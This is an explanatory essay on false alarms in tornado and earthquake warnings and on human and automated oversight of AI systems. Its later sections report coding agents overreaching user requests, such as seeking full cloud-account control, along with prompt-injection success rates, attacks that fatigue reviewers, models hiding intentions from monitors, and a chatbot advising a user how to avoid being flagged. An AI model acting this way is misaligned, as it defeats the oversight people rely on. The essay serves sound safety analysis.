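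Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, however, and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Casualties also depend on housing. Most US tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. If the regression did not fully control for such differences, the estimated effect of false alarms would include some of their effect.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events, nearly all of them tornadoes or false alarms, and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's actual false-alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. For each ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds of acting fell by about 18%. If 60% of people act in one county, this estimate implies that about 55% would act in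 a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. For the same ten-point rise, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39%.

Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, as far as they knew, and urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. The survey used landlines, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. More seriously, the ratio varied only from county to county, so the study had at most 17 different values. Anything else that differed between those counties, such as how threatening the storm looked that day, could have produced the same pattern.

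The most obvious way false alarms could change behaviour is by reducing trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who considered the warning system inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action. A conference paper by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) describes a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched with the warnings issued there. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived.

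Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. A higher alert threshold therefore reduces distrust caused by false alarms but increases distrust caused by missed tornadoes. The survey responses were also hypothetical, and people who said they would ignore a warning may behave differently in a real storm.

### Four surveys that did not find the harm

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false over the previous five years. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

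The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action after a warning. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for each ten-point rise in the perceived ratio. Respondents who thought warnings were accurate were also more likely to have acted.

Chance alone does not easily explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues. The standard errors in the 2019 study imply that a ten-point rise in the actual ratio changes the odds of acting by between −6% and +15%. Trainor and colleagues' estimate of −18% is well outside that range.

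Lim and colleagues also asked how people react when a warning turns out to be false. Nearly 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Respondents reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than they felt during a warning.

Lim and colleagues conclude from these results that forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning should issue it, which goes further than their evidence allows. Their respondents were recalling what they had done, sometimes long afterwards, and people tend to describe themselves as more sensible than they were. The false alarm ratio was also very high almost everywhere in the sample. An increase from 80% to 90% might change little, even if an increase from 30% to 80% did a lot of damage.

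### Why the results could differ

People have little idea how many warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings did not correlate with the actual false alarm ratio in their county. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual ratio was above 50% in most of the areas studied.

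In Trainor and colleagues' data, the actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but the ratio they perceived did not. This is hard to reconcile with the simple cry-wolf explanation, in which people notice the errors, conclude that warnings are unreliable and stop responding. False alarms might still weaken the habit of sheltering without people keeping count, or people might copy neighbours who no longer shelter. The link between the actual ratio and behaviour could also be spurious.

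Near misses may explain some of the tolerance for false alarms. A warning that forecasters count as a false alarm can still come with hail, violent wind and a funnel cloud that never reaches the ground. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, and 41% described a reasonable warning for something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

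The official ratio can also miss false alarms that people experience. If a tornado touches down at one end of the warned area, the warning counts as correct, but people at the other end may have sheltered for half an hour under a clear sky. In October 2007 the weather service stopped warning whole counties and began warning smaller areas along the storm's likely path. Simmons and Sutter's data come from before that change, when a typical warning probably reached more people who were never in danger.

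Explaining false alarms afterwards might help, but people seldom get an explanation. Trainor and colleagues note that the weather service has no mechanism for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that openness by agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Mileti and Sorensen gave similar advice for dam emergencies. A message such as "the storm was rotating strongly but weakened before it reached you" would show people that an apparent mistake was a near miss, and sending it would take almost no effort.

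The studies also differed in whether they measured casualties, remembered actions or stated intentions, which need not change together. A person who goes to the window before sheltering, for example, might count as responding in a survey and still be injured. Some local experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that false alarms never matter. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of Carnation, Washington, drives to the evacuation site each time the town's alarm sounds and finds that nobody else is coming.

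The evidence favours a modest cry-wolf effect in some places over a large effect or none. The studies that found harm used different methods and have different weaknesses, so a single flaw probably doesn't explain all their results. But the best direct measurement of behaviour covers only 17 counties, and a larger sample did not reproduce its result.

### Road salt and stated probabilities

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning false alarms at random. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide when to salt a town's roads over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 20%.

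A computer program advised most of the students. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some students saw only the temperature forecast and the advice, while others also saw the probability. The roads froze on 18 nights. The last two columns measure how closely students followed the advice, where 1.00 means they made the same choices as students who received no advice.

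| Salting advised at | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Total cost of following the advice | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $56,000 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $55,000 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $60,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $70,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

False alarms produced a moderate cry-wolf effect. Students who received the most false alarms trusted the program least and made the worst decisions. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve compliance, trust or decisions. At a 40% threshold, compliance fell to the level seen with no advice, and the program missed more than half of the freezing nights.

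Adding the probability worked better than changing the threshold. At the 20% threshold, adding it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. A student who reads "30% chance of freezing" and then sees a mild night has no reason to think the forecast was wrong. Probabilities also seem to help with tornado warnings. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people understood and trusted warnings with a probability more than the usual outline on a map, although colour-coding caused several misunderstandings.

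The students risked only a few dollars and some embarrassment, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a frightened family behaves. Stating a probability also works better in flood and tornado warnings, which people have time to read, than in an earthquake alert that arrives five seconds before the shaking.

### Does any of this apply to earthquake alerts?

Researchers know much less about how people react to false or needless earthquake alerts. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* (McGuire, 2025) describes research on the negative outcomes of alerting as limited. It adds that ShakeAlert still needs to clarify which alerts to avoid, and that the answer varies by delivery channel and can depend on legal constraints.

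The more recent evidence is indirect. User feedback on Google's Android earthquake alerts does not show whether people who felt no shaking took the next alert less seriously. The complaints in Los Angeles in 2019 suggest that some users want alerts for harmless earthquakes, but people who are tired of alerts may delete the app without complaining.

People might tolerate false earthquake alarms more readily than false tornado alarms, because getting under a table for a few seconds is less inconvenient than spending half an hour in a basement. But a small loss of trust could be more dangerous in an earthquake. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do. With 13 minutes' notice of a tornado, they can turn on the television and still reach shelter, but in an earthquake, looking for more information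 would use up the whole warning.

Researchers could use Japan's false warning of October 2026 to measure how false alarms affect trust, because the mobile operator Docomo did not deliver it. At the next real warning, they could compare how Docomo's customers and their neighbours on other networks respond. The two groups live in the same towns and probably differ little in their attitudes to earthquakes. Some Docomo customers will have heard other people's phones or seen the news, so the comparison would understate any effect.

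### A machine's mistake and a person's

People tend to lose confidence in a computer's forecasts faster than in a person's after seeing both make mistakes, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. If this applies to public alerts, a false alert would reduce trust more when software sends it than when a forecaster does.

None of the tornado studies tests whether false alarms affect trust differently when software issues the warning, because human forecasters issued all the warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn's students received their advice from a program, but no group received the same advice from a person. Comparing reactions to Hawaii's missile alert, which a person sent, and Nevada's false earthquake alert, which software produced, would not help either, because a nuclear attack is far more frightening than an earthquake.

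Trainor and colleagues' interviews suggest that the reason for an error may matter more than who made it. Many respondents distinguished an honest forecast that turned out wrong from a warning with no basis. About 7% thought of a false alarm as a test or malfunction, such as a siren going off by accident. They were slightly more likely to have done nothing during the tornado warning, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

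By that reasoning, people might forgive software that overestimates a real earthquake more readily than software that reports one that never happened because of faulty sensors. This is a guess, which researchers could test by sending volunteers the same false alert, telling half of them that a forecaster issued it and half that a computer did, and varying the explanation given afterwards. The volunteers' responses to the next alert would show whether the stated source or the explanation matters.

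### What a false alert costs

To use the basic threshold rule, a designer has to assign a number to *C*, the harm a false alert does, including any loss of trust.

The immediate losses from a warning are fairly easy to estimate. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* calculates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion. That is about $11.50 an hour, or nearly $6 for each person under a half-hour warning. At the same rate, a needless earthquake alert that takes a minute from each of a million people wastes time worth about $190,000. Inflation would raise these figures, and they leave out injuries, stopped trains and fright.

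For the cost in trust, the tornado studies give a rough range. Imagine a county with ten warnings in three years, seven of them false, where 60% of people act on a warning. One more false warning raises the ratio from 70% to 72.7%. The calculation then has three steps:

1. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, the share of people who act falls from 60% to about 58.7%.
2. If three real tornadoes follow while the effect lasts, the county loses 3 × 1.3%, or about 4%, of the benefit of one warning that everybody obeys.
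3. On the same scale, a timely warning that 60% of people obey is worth 60%. The loss of trust alone therefore justifies a threshold of about 4/(60 + 4), or 6%.

The same calculation with their steeper estimate for sheltering gives about 14%. Lim and colleagues' results suggest a figure close to zero. The calculation ignores the trust gained from a correct warning, and including it would lower the threshold a little.

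These figures are all far below the 58% that Roulston and Smith derived from their simplest trust curve. That curve assumes that nobody responds once half of all warnings are false, yet people still shelter from tornadoes when about 70% of warnings are false. They also tried gentler curves. For an action that costs 1% of the loss it prevents, even a mild intolerance of false alarms raised the best threshold to about 30% if confident forecasts were common. When such forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%.

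A designer can therefore evaluate the decision twice, first assuming that false alarms don't reduce trust, then assuming that they reduce it enough for that loss alone to justify a 14% threshold. If the system should send the alert in both cases, the dispute among researchers doesn't matter for that decision. An alert telling people to go upstairs when there is a 30% chance of a flood would probably be justified in both cases. At a 5% chance it might not be, and a milder message that states the probability could be better than silence.

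These numbers come from places that receive several tornado warnings a year, so they are a poor guide to rare alerts. For people who have had only one or two earthquake alerts in their lives, a single false one is a large share of their experience, but they also face fewer real earthquakes in which the lost trust can do harm. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Operators could replace such borrowed numbers with their own by surveying a sample of recipients after every alert, true or false, to find out how many acted and how quickly. Even the weather service, which issues about 3,000 tornado warnings a year, does not do this well. Bewley and colleagues found that NOAA does not assess whether it communicates tornado risk effectively, and recommended that it study how its communication affects what people do.

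## AI systems that advise, act or raise the alarm

Unlike a tornado siren or an earthquake switch in a lift, which each do one job, general AI systems now advise doctors on diagnoses, run commands on people's computers and flag conversations that may point to a planned killing. Each use raises the question of whether a person should approve the machine's output before anything happens. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking the same question about aircraft and power stations long before chatbots existed.

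### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding how far to automate each part of a task. It divides the task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In Valencia, for example, software measured the rain and compared it with a threshold, but people had to choose the response and send the alert.

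Sheridan's ten-level scale describes the degree of automation. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) adds a level between 6 and 7.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
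| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do and does it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and reports only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Real-time approval is level 5 and a veto is level 6. A widely held principle in aviation is that the human must always keep final authority, which rules out level 6 and above. Inagaki thinks this principle is sometimes unsafe.

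### The aborted take-off

Inagaki's main example is an engine that fails while an aircraft is speeding down the runway. The pilot must either brake or carry on and take off with the power that remains. The argument goes as follows:

1. The correct choice depends on a speed called V1, calculated for each take-off. Below V1 the pilot should stop. From V1 onwards the pilot should continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.
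2. Close to V1, the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide and start braking.
3. Both the machine and the pilot can be wrong. The sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure, or can hesitate.
4. The cost of a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. A needless stop at low speed wastes time, while braking too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.
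5. The designer therefore compares the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it.

Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over whether to abort a takeoff when an engine seems to have failed. The pilot should decide when the plane is far below V1, the speed above which a takeoff should no longer be aborted. The computer should decide when the plane is almost at V1, if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, it depends on the circumstances.

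Suppose V1, the highest speed at which a pilot can safely begin to abort a takeoff, is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. If the alert comes at 80 knots, the pilot has 15 seconds before V1 and can easily spend 3 of them checking whether the alert is false. If it comes at 136 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to check will start braking at 148 knots, which is too late. A computer that braked without waiting for the pilot would still act on some false alerts, but near V1 that may be the smaller risk.

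In experiments, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed to the computer at the critical moment. A clearer display would still save the pilot a step. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out under pressure which action the message calls for. A display that read "abort" or "go" would state the action directly.

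Inagaki keeps a form of human approval, because the machine may act without an instruction only if the operator agreed beforehand to life-saving actions. Some combat aircraft have a system of this kind. It warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground, does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

The argument is strong for take-offs because crews know V1 before the aircraft moves, there are only two options, and everyone agrees on the goal. A crash at Nagoya in 1994 shows what can happen when a machine is set to pursue the wrong goal. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot of an Airbus to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot countered the pilot's attempts to descend until the aircraft stalled. An AI agent that misunderstands a request can make the same kind of mistake.

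### When approving advice is a real check

When an AI system only advises, the person making the decision adds safety only by catching the system's errors, and automation bias makes this less likely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

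NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice on half their cases scored 73.3%. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so. The 11.6-point gap understates the effect of the flawed advice because it includes the cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other half by more than 20 points on average.

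Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

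AI advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

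Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding an image-based explanation did not significantly reduce the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

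Rejecting correct advice from an AI may be just as important an error as accepting wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A checker who often rejects correct advice has a high *m* in the earlier formula, because many of the outputs the checker stops are true.

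In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. At those rates, if the software were right in 90% of cases, clinicians who used it would be right in only about 60%. Requiring their approval would block some of the software's errors but far more of its correct answers.

Human approval is a real check when the person has evidence that the machine did not supply, such as a blood test that could contradict an AI's diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people over-rely on AI less when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and that explanations also reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A doctor can quickly check a quoted drug dose against the official guideline, but judging whether a fluent account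 of a rare disease is right may take as long as making the diagnosis. The person approving also needs time to check and the authority to refuse.

### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one as it goes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Most commands are harmless, but a few could delete files or publish confidential data. Developers first dealt with this by prompting the user to approve each risky step in real time.

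Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this does not prove that people are careless. A better test is whether they notice a dangerous one. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

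Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a careful engineer would surely do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reducing interruptions. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script does not show what code the script contains.

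People seem to check better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that as these users gain experience, automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and interruptions rise from about 5% of steps to 9%. Experienced users rely less on approving actions beforehand and more on cancelling them, which works only if they notice the problem before the damage is done.

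### Letting routine actions through

Newer modes replace most prompts with rules and a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once.
2. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them.
3. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking.
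4. If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

In an early test, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code does not give permission to overwrite its history.

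OpenAI's version, used with its coding agent Codex, is similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases, so the user had 3 actions to decide on instead of 720.

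| Test | Check | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | Human testers | 13.6% |
| Planted commands | Anthropic's classifier | 89% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic's earlier classifier | 83% |
| Invented cases of overreach | OpenAI's reviewing agent | 90.3% |
| Invented attacks through hidden instructions | OpenAI's reviewing agent | 99.3% |

These tests differ too much to rank the two companies. Trębacz and colleagues add that the last figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, though researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

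Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's early error rates, the classifier would stop 83 of them and block about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistaken. US tornado warnings have a lower false-alarm ratio, but a mistaken block matters much less because the agent usually just has to try again. The 17 dangerous actions that got through would be the greater concern.

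Users could instead write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this and found that these rules protected users less than asking about actions as they came up. Only 26 of the 140 rules participants wrote settled anything in advance. The other 114 required the agent to ask, and users then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Advance approval failed here because people had mostly put off the decision. A flat ban would have stopped every unwanted use of private data in the study without blocking any action the task required.

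Neither company presents its automatic check as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, and a model that hid its intentions might make a harmful request look routine. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible if people save their attention for those changes, because someone who has already clicked through 50 prompts that day is unlikely to read the next one closely.

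### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then decided the user had broken the company's rules. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025. The reviewers also considered referring the case to the police, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the safety staff had wanted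 to alert the police.

The attacker then used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. The journalist Mark Follman later reviewed large parts of the chat history. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) and Vennavally-Rao's article describe violent fantasies, talk of weapons, and advice from the chatbot on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI has not answered Follman's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

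People stopped this alert by applying a threshold that they or their colleagues had set in advance. The automated system had already found the first account. Lack of time did not cause the missed warning either, because a week of human review would have used about 3% of the period between the ban and the attack.

OpenAI has since changed that threshold. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

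The timing of the change in criteria matters because, if OpenAI relaxed the rule before the attack, a second look at accounts it had already banned might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts dated from "several months ago", and Global News could not get a more exact answer. In March 2026 Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any organisation that lowers a threshold of this kind should probably reassess its earlier cases without being asked.

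It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge this claim. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026), and the company is contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

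### The price of a lower threshold

The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects to answering the attack with more reports to the police and wants AI companies to be more open about how they handle such cases. The privacy concern is serious because people tell chatbots about violent daydreams, novels they are writing, abusive partners and thoughts of suicide. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of someone in distress, and fear of being reported could stop others from seeking help.

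Suppose 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and software flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Suppose also that reviewers forward 80% of the real cases and 1% of the others under a strict rule, but 95% of the real cases and 5% of the others under a flexible one.

| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| People planning an attack whom the company reports | 72 | about 86 |
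| Other people whom it reports | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 7% | 2% |

The flexible rule finds about 14 more people planning an attack and reports 4,000 more who are not, or roughly 300 mistaken reports for each correct one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. A good chance of preventing a school shooting would justify 300 quiet checks of police records and gun licences, but not 300 armed raids. Referrals also don't always prevent attacks. If the police could stop only one in ten, there would be 3,000 mistaken reports for each attack prevented.

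A staged response would reduce this harm, as it does for factories in an earthquake. A small specialist unit could check cases with weak evidence and discard the information if it found nothing else. Visiting someone's home would require stronger evidence. The main reason to send police cases that fall short of "imminent" is that they can combine a doubtful report with records that the company doesn't have.

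Sending reports to the police automatically would be a mistake in most cases. In the example above, fewer than one in a thousand of the accounts that the software flagged belonged to someone planning an attack, and staff would usually have time to check the accounts first. The case is different when a user describes an attack already under way, because minutes matter and the police can send a car while staff read the conversation.

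### Where the comparison with warning systems fails

An earthquake warning system has one narrow task and can take only a few actions, and its operators can measure its error rate against actual earthquakes. These features make advance approval possible because officials know roughly what they are approving, but a general AI system often has none of them.

An AI agent can write new programs, so nobody can list beforehand every mistake it might make. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, which the classifier blocked. Error rates are also less dependable, because many are measured on invented cases and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Updates can remove safeguards, as a routine one did in Japan's earthquake software, and AI companies replace their models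 every few months.

Unlike earthquakes, people can study an alert threshold and try to evade it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned with a second account. Other attackers hide instructions in web pages or files to take over an AI agent that reads them, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with automatic review. An average failure rate can understate the risk because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

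Attackers can also target the human reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks designed to wear down reviewers with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. People might also trigger false alarms deliberately. If chatbot companies reported threats automatically, someone could type a threat into another person's account to send the police to that person's home.

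Copies of one model also share its faults. When a doctor misreads a scan, the error affects one patient, but a flaw in a widely used model can produce the same misreading in thousands of hospitals on the same day. A second copy of the model is not an independent check on the first, just as Nevada's seismometers were not independent sources when they shared a communications link. The same concern applies to AI that summarises nuclear warnings for leaders.

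Developers can make the second check more independent by giving it different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's own comments or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's comments therefore cannot influence the classifier, and most instructions hidden in those files and pages never reach it. The classifier is also closer to a traditional warning system than the agent is, because it has one task, a measurable error rate and two possible outputs. Designers who cannot predict everything a general system might do can at least put a narrow automatic check on its most dangerous actions.

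### The case for trusting AI more than a siren

These comparisons arguably understate what AI can do. A siren on a river gauge cannot tell a flood from a broken sensor, but a general AI system can compare the gauge's reading with rainfall, camera images and emergency calls, and summarise the evidence for an official. In Valencia, software that read the emailed rainfall warnings alongside the emergency calls might have pointed the committee to the right river in seconds.

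AI can also take account of context that a fixed threshold ignores. Before an agent discards changes to a program, Anthropic's classifier receives information on whether unsaved work would be lost. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public. A person could check both, but would have to stop each time. Software can check them for every command, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's performance did not decline over a long session.

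A human check may not improve on an AI's judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI opinions improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If that result holds in real clinics, requiring a doctor's approval would add delay without catching many errors. A doctor would still need to examine the patient and notice anything missing from the information given to the AI.

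An AI system's ability to explain itself is the weakest part of the case for using it. A model can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer, and Anthropic's classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it could read the agent's own messages. The ability to gather evidence quickly is more valuable. An AI system that warned of a flood could attach the gauge readings, a camera image and the number of emergency calls from each street, so an official with two minutes to spare could check the danger without trusting the software's account.
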